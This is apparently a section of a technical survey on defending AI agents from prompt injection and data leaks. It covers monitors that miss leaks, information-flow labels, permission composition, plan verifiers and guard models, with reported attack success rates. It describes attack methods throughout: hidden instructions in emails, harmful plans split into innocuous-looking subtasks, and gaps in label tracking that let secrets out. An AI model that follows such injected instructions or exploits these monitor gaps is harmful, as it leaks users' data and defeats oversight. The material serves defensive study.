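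In practice, language models did badly at detecting leaks from single runs. Pandey and colleagues had nine models judge the assistant's actions one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never blocked a leaking run. Kimi K2.6 blocked three, but it also blocked one harmless run, so it was probably just being cautious. All nine always blocked a run that forwarded data in an obviously improper way. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight identified the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. All 30 pairs contained a leak, so these results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag a harmless pair.

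A deployed monitor also has only one run to examine unless someone gives the agent the same task again with a different hidden reason. Even then, an agent that chooses partly at random may offer different slots by chance. The auditor therefore needs many runs and a statistical test, and no finite number of runs can give certainty.

It is also unclear how often agents break this rule. Pandey and colleagues ran 80 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak, which makes a rate above 3.7% unlikely for that task. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but only because a program counted an irrelevant word. The proof applies to monitors of any model, but the trials tested only one model in one situation.

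An operator who needs to detect such leaks can tolerate false alarms, audit the agent offline on varied cases, or compare runs while the agent works. Judging by their published designs, none of the six defences that Pandey and colleagues reviewed compares runs. Preventing the leaks may be simpler. If the scheduling assistant receives a calendar that shows only free and busy times, the confidential reasons can't affect its offers, but it also can't use those reasons helpfully, for instance by leaving extra time after a difficult meeting.

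A monitor that keeps no memory between tasks can miss an attack when the attacker spreads the evidence over many tasks. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that if all of such a monitor's inputs look the same with and without an attack, it detects attacks no more often than it raises false alarms, however capable it is.

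## Enforcement by composed permissions and data labels

Some safeguards use ordinary code instead of a model's judgement to decide which tool calls to allow. A program records what the agent has read, or which tools it has, and applies fixed rules to each new call. A hijacked model can still propose a forbidden call, but the program blocks it whatever justification the model gives. Because the program relies entirely on its labels and rules, a wrong label reliably produces a wrong decision.

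### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of these designs. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third condition because it also covers actions such as making a payment or deleting a record. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to supply some other reliable check.

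An email assistant that reads incoming mail (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C) has all three properties. The developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. Each option makes the assistant less useful, but the developer can compare them before writing any code.

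An agent may also change configuration during a session, but only in one direction. It can start with A and C to browse the open web, then gain access to internal systems if it loses outside communication at the same time. Restoring communication later would be unsafe because any hostile text from the web would still be in the agent's context.

The rule treats all private data alike, so an agent that reads a web page and the canteen menu on the company intranet, then posts to a customer forum, reaches the rule's limit. The rule also covers only the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta says it is not enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes.

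### One label for the session or one for each value

Data labels allow finer distinctions. In the simplest arrangement, the whole session has one label. When the agent opens a confidential file, the session becomes confidential and stays so until it ends. This is easy to build and hard to evade, because the system treats everything the model writes afterwards as if it might contain something from the file. But opening a confidential file in the morning can block an unrelated public post in the afternoon.

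The alternative is to label each value, such as a file, a message or a single field in a table. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how such labels combine. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text based on both. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted.

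Labels are hardest to track through the model itself. When it reads two documents and writes a paragraph, the surrounding software can't tell which document the paragraph came from. The safe default is to give the paragraph the combined label of everything the model has read, which is again a session label. Separate labels therefore help mostly with data that the model handles without seeing.

### Composing the policies of a whole tool set

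Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft work at the level of the session. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor, published in July 2026, takes the six-part policy attached to each tool and computes one policy for the whole set before the agent starts. It does so in four steps:

1. It looks for outright contradictions between policies.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool declares. The settings are allow, restrict and deny, so one "deny" outweighs any number of "allows".
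3. It works out how data may flow. The session takes the highest sensitivity level of any tool, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. If one tool's data must stay inside the organisation, that ban covers the whole session. A session at Confidential or above can't include a tool that sends data out, and the session may run only in network zones that every tool permits.
4. It compares the controls from the second step with the data flow from the third. If a control on data leaving the organisation is at "deny", the session handles anything above Public and some tool sends data out, it rejects the set.

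A set that passes gets a session no longer than the shortest time limit among its tools. Each calculation uses a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. For sensitivity, with C₀ as the level of the input data, the rule is

C_session = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

Network zones show why the program needs the whole set. Suppose three tools may run in these zones:

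- tool 1: {A, B}
- tool 2: {B, C}
- tool 3: {A, C}

Tool 1 can run in A or B, tool 2 in B or C, and tool 3 in A or C. Each pair has one place where both can run, so a reviewer who checked every pair would have approved the three tools. But {A, B} ∩ {B, C} ∩ {A, C} is empty, so there is nowhere to run all three.

The program has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the session's highest level, so a web client rated Public can't take part in a session that handles Confidential data. Taint mode drops that requirement but still keeps data above Public away from tools that send data out. Schneider and colleagues say that pairwise review can miss a failure only in the part of the calculation that deals with zones. In taint mode, the fourth step also appears to allow such a failure, since one tool can supply the "deny", another the internal data and a third the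 means of sending it out.

They ran the program on every combination of the 16 policies in their catalogue:

| Combinations blocked | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies (120) | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies (560) | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count combinations on paper and are not success rates. Nobody attacked the system and no agent tried to finish a task, so the figures don't measure attacks stopped or work lost. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the figures also depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread across the four levels.

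The catalogue gives some idea of daily use. It rates the file-editing tools Confidential and the shell command tool Restricted, so in clearance mode a coding agent could not edit a program and run it in the same session. Taint mode allows that but still blocks combining file reading with web search, which programmers do routinely. The email tool is incompatible with every other policy in both modes. Read literally, the fourth step would reject it even on its own, because it handles Internal data, sends data out and has its own "deny".

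Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that an over-strict policy can be fixed later, unlike a data leak. The program reports which policy caused each rejection, which makes the fix easier to find. They also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions, which is safe only if files keep their labels between sessions. Otherwise, one session could save a secret to a file and the next could send it.

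A second phase runs while the agent works, because a tool's declared level doesn't show which data the tool will open. The program looks up the label of each file or record when it is opened, raises the session's label if necessary and never lowers it. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries. The query succeeds, but when the agent later tries to upload something to the cloud, the program blocks it and ends the session.

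The evidence for this phase is three such examples. Going by the catalogue, the first phase would have refused all three sets of tools, since each combines a tool for internal data with one that sends data out. The examples therefore show how the second phase works without showing what it adds to the first.

### CaMeL and its leaks

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) labels individual values and keeps untrusted ones away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes a privileged model that plans the tool calls and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content and returns values but can't call tools. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. An interpreter between the two models runs the plan step by step, records where each value came from and checks tool calls against the policy.

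Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of a meeting in an email and put it in the calendar. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the date, and creates the event. An instruction hidden in the email may produce a wrong date, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the privileged model never reads the email.

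The labels matter when untrusted or secret data reaches a tool that the plan legitimately uses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail will also let through a plausible message containing a secret. CaMeL can instead check where the data in that message came from.

However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in the tracking. In one, a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, such as a bank balance being below a threshold. CaMeL raises the variable's label when the change happens. If the balance is above the threshold, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, so anyone who sees that it hasn't changed can infer that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

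The other leak occurs outside the interpreter, where ordinary, untracked code retries a plan after the policy has blocked it. Whether the policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of that secret. A single bit would hardly matter, and most systems of this kind tolerate it, but enough retries reveal the whole secret.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and still has the first gap. It also lets untrusted data determine which of the branches already in the plan runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the email describes it as urgent and to wait otherwise, whoever wrote the email decides whether to pay or wait.

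Garby and colleagues built an agent in a small programming language with machine-checked security proofs. The proofs establish a form of noninterference that allows leaks through whether a program finishes. They tested the agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public collection of office-style tasks with injection attacks. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

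In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment even with no policies in force, so this test can't measure how much protection the policy checks add. Either separating the two models was enough, or the models would have ignored these attacks anyway.

Other successors check the plan before it runs. The agents in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) write programs in a language whose type system rejects code that could leak a secret. The agents could still summarise classified incident reports and anonymise employee reviews by passing the text to a trusted model. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about a whole run, including rules that a required step must eventually happen. CaMeL has no natural way to express such rules because it checks policy at each tool call.

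### FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system in the paper by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model look at hidden data, though doing so has a drawback. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a named colleague. The agent fetches the emails and stores them in one variable. An isolated model without tools summarises them, and the summary is stored in a second variable, which the agent sends to the colleague. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could make the summary useless, but couldn't change who receives it.

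Some tasks require the planning model to read a message before choosing the next step. It may open the variable that holds the message, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy blocks many later actions. A less restrictive option is to have the isolated model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A single bit leaves little room for a hidden instruction, so the policy can allow an untrusted answer of that size.

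Enforcement relies mainly on two rules. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, even against a basic agent that simply labelled its whole conversation.

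So a plain session label was enough to stop these attacks. The reason to prefer FIDES is the amount of work the agent can still do. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the conversation, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
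| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with a single label 42%, and FIDES 50%. FIDES therefore recovered about a fifth of the tasks lost with a single label. It did worse than the single-label design on travel, where many tools could run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked. The single-label design lost nothing there, while GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables in FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

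Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes of that sort. But they can't recover all of the loss, because some of it is intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. An injected instruction is also text in a file, and it has the same label as a legitimate one.

FIDES is designed not to track what an agent's choices reveal. The scheduling assistant that offers Tuesday or Wednesday depending on a confidential appointment would pass FIDES's checks, as long as the message contained no text from the appointment. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter rule because it would have prevented the agent from writing to anything public after reading a secret.

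### A confidential file on its way out

In ChainCaps, a value's label lists the places the value may still go. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this list a budget. When a tool t turns some inputs into an output y, the output keeps only the permissions that every input has and that the tool passes on:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Their example is an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. Suppose the budgets are:

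- B(salaries) = {display}
- B(benchmarks) = {display, email, web}
- Pass(summarise) = {display, email, web}

Then B(summary) = {display}. The user can read the summary on screen, but when the agent tries to email it to an outside address, ChainCaps finds no email permission and blocks the call. Translating or shortening the summary first would not get around the block, because an intersection never adds permissions. The budget records where the text came from, which nothing did in the earlier example of the file reader and the web client.

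A list of destinations can also express policies that a scale from public to secret can't. With ten destinations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of permissions. A system with one label per value would need 1,024 labels to distinguish them, while a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program that monitors each call between the agent and its MCP connectors. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps and 0% to 4.8% with it. Agents using it still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts saved for later or data passed between shell commands, which the proxy couldn't monitor.

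That completion rate is far higher than the one for FIDES, but the tasks were different, and Jiang and colleagues wrote their own. On a harder group of harmless scenarios, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%. The cause is the problem with models described above. Once the salary figures are in the model's context, the proxy has to assume that everything the model writes may depend on them. Clearing the context's budget at the start of each new task reduced wrongful blocks to 20%.

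Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through a simplified version of FIDES. On the recordings from Claude Sonnet 4, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attacks and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.7%. The comparison doesn't show which of the two systems is better, because the simplified version used a single scale of secrecy, whereas Costa and colleagues' FIDES labelled data with its permitted readers.

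### Rules about combinations and their order

A program can also check for dangerous combinations directly. CAPSPLIT-IB, the defence from *Unsafe Only in Combination* that cut attack success from 27.03% to 1.18%, uses something much like a list of minimal unsafe sets. The accompanying test uses matched variants of existing tasks to estimate how much more risk untrusted text, private data and an outside channel create together than separately. The abstract reports that CAPSPLIT-IB allows more useful work on context-dependent tasks than defences that track data flow, but it gives no completion rate, so it is unclear how much useful work is lost in exchange for the added safety.

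*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies rules about the order of tool use. In its main example, one tool reads a company database and another updates a project on GitHub. ToolGuardian admits both tools, and the task permits both actions. But one rule forbids an external update after a sensitive read unless the operator has listed that flow as an exception, so ToolGuardian blocks the workflow.

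This rule depends only on the order of the two calls, so it would also block an update that changed a due date and contained nothing from the database. ChainCaps could in principle allow that update if the date had come from elsewhere and the model had not read the records.

Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several, and it decided all 20 correctly. They acknowledge that they wrote the rules and the scenarios together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program does what they intended. A more informative test removed the rules about combinations from a conventionally programmed version, which still got all 12 single calls right but only 4 of the 8 scenarios with several calls. A language model applying the policy scored 20 out of 20 with the rules written out in full and 15 without them.

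ToolGuardian inspects each tool before admitting it. Its evaluation measured how many harmless tools were rejected or restricted, but not how this affected task completion. At the most thorough level of inspection, it rejected seven of eight malicious tools and two of eight harmless ones, and admitted the other six harmless tools only with restrictions. One of the rejected harmless tools was an ordinary program for controlling a terminal. It could run code and take screenshots, which are normal functions for such a program but can also be used for spying.

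### When the labels are wrong

All of these programs trust their labels. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of writing the manifests, the files that state what each tool reads and where its output may go:

| Manifests written by | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

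Bad manifests failed in both directions, letting most attacks through while blocking half of the legitimate work.

Even the middle row is less comforting than it looks, because an attacker needs only one mistake. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, works out the consequence. If each of M sensitive tools independently has a wrong label with probability p, the chance that at least one leaves a way out is

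1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With p = 0.08, the program blocks 92% of attempted leaks however many tools there are, but the chance of at least one opening rises from 22% with 3 sensitive tools to 99% with 60. Karunanithi confirmed this by running simulated catalogues through ChainCaps and a second system, OpenAPPA, on the same test paths. The two systems made the same decision on all 488,400 paths, so a better enforcement program would not have helped.

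In practice, labeling mistakes are not independent. Karunanithi had 15 language models label 114 tools from four real MCP servers, and compared the results with rules written by OpenAPPA's developers. On average, the models' labels blocked 89% of attacks, yet 9 of the 15 sets left at least one route to the outside open. If the errors had been independent, practically all 15 sets would have left a route open, but some models made many errors and others made none.

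Giving the models the organisation's written policy reduced the number of open sets to six, although the average error rate rose slightly. Two small models made 155 of the 175 errors. Three recent Claude models made one error between them in 279 decisions, and that error was enough to leave a set open. To commit a theft, an attacker would still have to find an open route and get the agent to use it.

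Tests limited to web requests can miss such errors too, because many of the models' mistakes concerned email or files. In one simulation of 200-tool catalogues, testing only web requests found an opening in 30% of the catalogues, while testing all three channels found one in 99%.

Schneider and colleagues propose that each tool's developer write its policy and that a central security team set minimum levels. Developers know best what their tools do, but they have a reason to choose the most permissive policy under which the tool runs smoothly. The arrangement is sensible, though Karunanithi's figures suggest that the central team would have to check every label, not just a sample.

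### Exceptions and tired approvers

If a session's label can only rise, the agent will eventually get stuck. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once such a label has blocked an outgoing message, nothing else the agent reads can unblock it. The paper's system, whose public version is OpenAPPA, therefore lets an authority (a person, a program or another model) approve that one message, or lets an approved filter remove the secret part.

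The agent can also avoid the problem by opening an untrusted page in a temporary branch. The branch takes on the page's label, returns an answer from a fixed set of options, and disappears. The main session keeps its old label, but an attacker can still make the branch choose the wrong option. In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, with utility scores between 64.2% and 91%.

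APPA also adds the label a call will produce to the session's label before deciding whether to allow the call. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check of the session's existing label alone would let the email go out, because the session is still clean before the call.

Because each approval takes someone's attention, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count how often an agent has to ask. They built a planner on top of FIDES that is given the policies in advance and can plan actions that comply with them. If an email contains ten tasks, an agent that reads it as untrusted text needs ten approvals, while their agent can ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do all ten. On AgentDojo, this planner needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than the comparison systems, and without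 any approvals it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

These counts measure only how often the user is interrupted, on the assumption that the user answers correctly. With fewer interruptions, more can depend on each answer. If the user vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction in it, the agent will trust that instruction along with the rest of the email. APPA instead ties each approval to one exact call, which limits the damage from a careless click but requires more clicks.

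Meta warns of users "blindly confirming" a request, and Kravchenko and colleagues mention approval fatigue as a known drawback. None of the experiments here measures the problem. That is an awkward omission, since every system here either sends hard cases to a person or leaves them unfinished.

### Destruction without disclosure

Most of these rules concern where data goes. In the deleted-archive attack, an agent destroyed the only copy of a document, but no secret data moved. The runtime checks of Schneider and colleagues detect only data leaving the organisation, so they would not have stopped the deletion.

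Trust labels help prevent some destructive actions. If a stranger's email tells an agent to delete a folder, FIDES blocks the deletion because untrusted text led to it. But in the archive attack, the instructions came through the user's own account, which FIDES labels as trusted. The Rule of Two counts deletion under property C, but it allows C for an agent that has private data and reads nothing untrusted.

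Rules about past actions come closer. An operator using APPA could forbid the agent to clear out archives after it has deleted an original. However, APPA's record of past actions only grows, so the ban would remain even after the user had restored the document, until someone approved an exception. A rule that lets the agent delete a file only after making a backup has a worse flaw, because the record would still show the backup after the agent had deleted it. A sound rule has to depend on how many copies exist now. APPA allows operators to connect trusted programs that work out facts of this kind, such as a running total of spending, but someone has to anticipate the need to count copies before the last one is deleted.

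## Enforcement by models that review whole plans

A language model that reads an agent's whole plan can infer the combined effect of the steps, so it may detect that the plan would delete the last copy of a document even if nobody wrote a rule against that. However, its judgement is less predictable than a fixed rule.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

The Compositional Intent Verifier is for systems with an orchestrator, a model that splits a request into subtasks and gives them to other agents. The verifier is a separate model that reads all the subtasks together before the first agent starts. It labels the plan safe, unsafe or uncertain. If it labels a plan unsafe, it must quote the clause of company policy that the plan would break.

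*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who wants board members to see live customer figures on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the account records, reformat them and publish them to an outside reporting service. Each step is routine, but together they send customers' personal data outside the company without the agreement that company policy requires. Ahad and colleagues assume the employee is malicious, but an honest one who didn't know the policy could make the same request.

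The test used 14 requests from finance, security and human resources, which a language model had written to sound routine while leading to a violation. Ten of them (71%) counted as successful attacks. This rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary office requests lead to violations, because these were written to do so. The detailed results mark only nine of the ten as confirmed. In the tenth, the harm was visible in a single subtask, and excluding it lowers the rate to 64%.

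Only two of the six families of safety classifiers determined whether an attack counted, and they passed all 42 subtasks, although the abstract describes every subtask as passing all six. Another family, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42, but it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless subtasks, so its warnings were of little use. PromptGuard reviewed whole plans and flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans, but it also flagged all eight harmless ones. Reviewing the whole plan does not help if the classifier is designed to detect a different problem.

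### What ten out of ten means

Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and a set of data-flow rules together detected all ten attacks with no false positives. But they counted an attack as successful only if the verifier had classified the plan as unsafe, so the verifier was bound to detect all ten. They would have counted any violation it missed as a failed attack.

That may have happened. In the four failed attacks, the verifier was uncertain, but another model judged that each plan broke policy, and the data-flow rules also flagged three of the plans. If those three really were violations, the verifier caught 10 of 13 violations.

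The data-flow rules had no part in the definition, so their score is more informative. They caught nine of the ten plans. The one they missed put client data in a shareable link, which did not match the keywords the rules used to recognise an outside channel. The verifier did recognise it, because a model can identify a channel that nobody listed and so catch a harm that labels miss. The rules also caught the two plans, of the ten the verifier judged "unsafe", for which its confidence was only 0.12 and 0.23.

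No false positives occurred on the eight harmless plans tested, but that is too few to rule out a fairly high error rate. The same is true of OpenAI's eight disclosure tasks.

### Whether plan review is necessary and sufficient

Ahad and colleagues call review of the plan before it runs "both necessary and sufficient" to close the gap. The argument that it is necessary is a good one, since checks on single subtasks, such as separate filters for image and text, can't catch harm that exists only in the combination.

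The paper's two theorems don't show that its 14 cases were of this kind. The first restates what it means for a subtask to pass a classifier. The second is that no better classifier could succeed, but the evidence for it is that the existing ones failed.

The paper's own measurements suggest that a better check on single steps would have caught most of the violations. When a model applied the policy rubric to each subtask separately, the highest score was 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 cases. A whole plan with that score counts as a violation. Another test, in which a model reasoned through the plan in stages, found a violation within a single step in all 14 cases. These checks may have been too strict, since the rubric also flagged five harmless variants of the requests. But the classifiers that failed were mostly built to recognise toxic or dangerous content, while the verifier checked for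 breaches of company policy. Some of the verifier's advantage probably came from that difference rather than from seeing the whole plan.

Data labels also weaken the claim that whole-plan review is necessary. A system such as FIDES would carry the label on the customer records through to the publishing step and could block publication there. Ahad and colleagues object that such systems act only after the subtasks have passed the classifiers, but blocking the last step would still keep the data inside the company.

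The evidence that plan review is sufficient is even weaker. Language models simulated the agents in all 14 scenarios, and Ahad and colleagues have not yet tested the verifier on a working product. In Steinberg and Gal's experiments on coding agents, reviewers that saw all the accumulated changes still approved about a quarter of the exploitable ones as routine. A plan also describes only one run, so a reviewer can't use it to detect leaks that appear only when someone compares two runs.

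Ahad and colleagues also warn that better planning models will make these attacks more successful. A smaller orchestrator, Llama 3.1 8B, produced successful attacks for only 5 of the 14 requests, but it produced no plan for another 5. Of the 9 plans it did produce, 5 succeeded, which is too close to the larger orchestrator's 10 of 14 to support a trend.

### Feedback on each call

Many agents never write a complete plan, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for these agents. Before each tool call, a guard model reads the user's request, the earlier calls and results, the list of tools and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call comes from an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

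If the guard finds a problem, the system sends the analysis back to the agent, which can choose a different action and continue the task. Earlier systems such as LlamaFirewall simply end the run. Mou and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same guard model, on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another public collection of agent tasks with injection attacks. In ASB, the injected instruction arrives either with the user's request or in a tool's result:

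| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded: no guard / stop / feedback | Tasks completed: no guard / stop / feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 1.0% / 1.2% | 26.9% / 20.8% / 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB, in request | 82.3% / 5.5% / 6.8% | 12.5% / 2.8% / 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB, in tool result | 80.0% / 5.5% / 6.2% | 48.0% / 46.6% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 1.1% / 1.8% | 42.6% / 36.5% / 42.7% |
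| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, in request | 95.3% / 5.8% / 7.3% | 18.8% / 4.0% / 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, in tool result | 86.5% / 6.5% / 7.0% | 52.3% / 50.0% / 58.1% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as ending the run did, and the agents completed more of their tasks. Averaged over the six rows, attack success fell from about 70% to 5%. The abstract understates this drop of about 65 percentage points by calling it a 65% reduction. Completed tasks rose by about 7 points, somewhat less than the "approximately 10%" in the abstract.

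An agent may complete more tasks with a guard because a hijacked agent wastes effort on the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o took an average of 6.4 steps per task without the guard and 3.8 with it.

Mou and colleagues found that attacks through tool results succeeded 7.0% of the time when the Qwen agent received the full feedback, and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating without the analysis. On AgentHarm's openly harmful requests, which the agent should refuse, the full feedback raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 62.5% to 94.3%.

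Both agents use models from 2024. AgentDojo is a more independent test of the guard than ASB. The guard's training data included three of ASB's ten subject areas, which gave it some help even though Mou and colleagues tested it on the other seven.

These experiments also don't show how well the guard detects harm that exists only in a combination of calls. Mou and colleagues sort unsafe calls by cause (a malicious request or an injected instruction) and by form (a harmful tool or a harmless tool with risky arguments). None of these categories covers a series of harmless calls like the one in the deleted-archive attack. The guard receives the history needed to recognise such a series, but it was trained on prompts of at most 4,096 tokens (very roughly 3,000 words), which a long task can easily exceed.

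### False alarms from guard models

In the ToolSafe experiments, GPT-4o acting as a guard on recorded AgentDojo runs caught every unsafe call but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones, a figure inferred from its published accuracy. An injected instruction anywhere in the history often led it to treat every later call as suspect.

Mou and colleagues' guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If those errors were independent, a task with ten safe calls would have at least one false alarm about half the time. This is another reason to prefer feedback, since the agent can then try again after a false alarm instead of losing the whole task.

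Those figures also depend on the threshold, because they count calls the guard rated "controversial" as unsafe. If an operator blocked only the calls rated clearly unsafe, the guard would catch 53% of unsafe calls instead of 89%.

### Judging a picture and a sentence together

CrossGuard applies the same idea to modalities. It is a small model that reads an image and a text together and decides whether to pass them to the main model. It could therefore treat "Should I go for it?" differently with a photo taken from a roof edge than with an image of a job offer.

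Such a guard is hard to train because there are few examples of pairs that are harmless separately but harmful together. Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, trained another model to generate these pairs, then added openly harmful examples and ordinary questions about pictures. They tested the guard on SIUO, a public set of 167 such pairs written by people. CrossGuard let through nine pairs (5.4%). GPT-4o gave an unsafe response to 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 24.0%, while JailDAM, another guard, missed 81.4%.

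The generated examples account for most of the improvement. Without them, the same guard missed 60.3% of the SIUO pairs. SIUO was not part of the training data, so CrossGuard can't have done well on it just by memorising the generated examples. Across five test sets, four of which contain openly harmful requests, CrossGuard missed an average of 2.8%.

Zhang and colleagues measured false refusals with MMBench, a public set of ordinary questions about pictures. They describe CrossGuard as keeping high utility, whereas JailDAM and another guard, HiddenDetect, blocked a large share of the harmless questions. But ordinary questions are an easier test than harmless pairs that closely resemble harmful ones, such as the job offer with the ambiguous question. A guard that flagged every vague question about a decision could still do well on MMBench, though its users would soon notice the false refusals.

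### How well current agents resist prompt injection

A guard has less to catch if the agent itself ignores hidden instructions. Anthropic publishes detailed figures on this, and they improved quickly during 2026.

In February, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat's report on the system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Both of these later percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all of them, so some scenarios were probably much more vulnerable than others.

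Two months later, single attack attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 0.4% of the time in computer use, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the model's card. In browsing, attacks succeeded in 1 of 148 cases without additional safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, succeeded in none of 129 browsing scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

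Anthropic has since released newer models. A review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement against instructions hidden in outside content. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks of the same kind, and a busy browser agent reads many pages. These tests also cover only instructions from outsiders, so a model that ignored all of them could still carry out the plan to publish customer records, because its user requested it.

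Defences that depend on a model's judgement generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks. In the STAC experiments, for example, the safety instructions were less effective by the third attempt.

### Cost, delay and accountability

A program that compares data labels adds almost no delay, but Mou and colleagues' guard took 1.36 seconds per check. That is acceptable for a task with four calls, but in a run of about 1,800 actions, like the Mythos 5 incident, the checks would add about 40 minutes. AGrail, a guard that works through checklists, took 8.75 seconds per check. Feedback also lengthened the agent's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B, which makes the agent more expensive to run. A plan verifier adds less overhead because it runs once per plan, but it can't respond to anything the agents discover later.

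Code-based rules and reviewing models also make different mistakes. Code-based rules repeat the same mistake whenever a label is wrong or a channel is missing, and they block a lot of legitimate work, as FIDES did. A reviewing model can allow more of that work because it considers the purpose of a call, but its answer may change with the wording. It may also have to read the attacker's text as part of the history, so the attacker can try to influence the reviewer as well as the agent.

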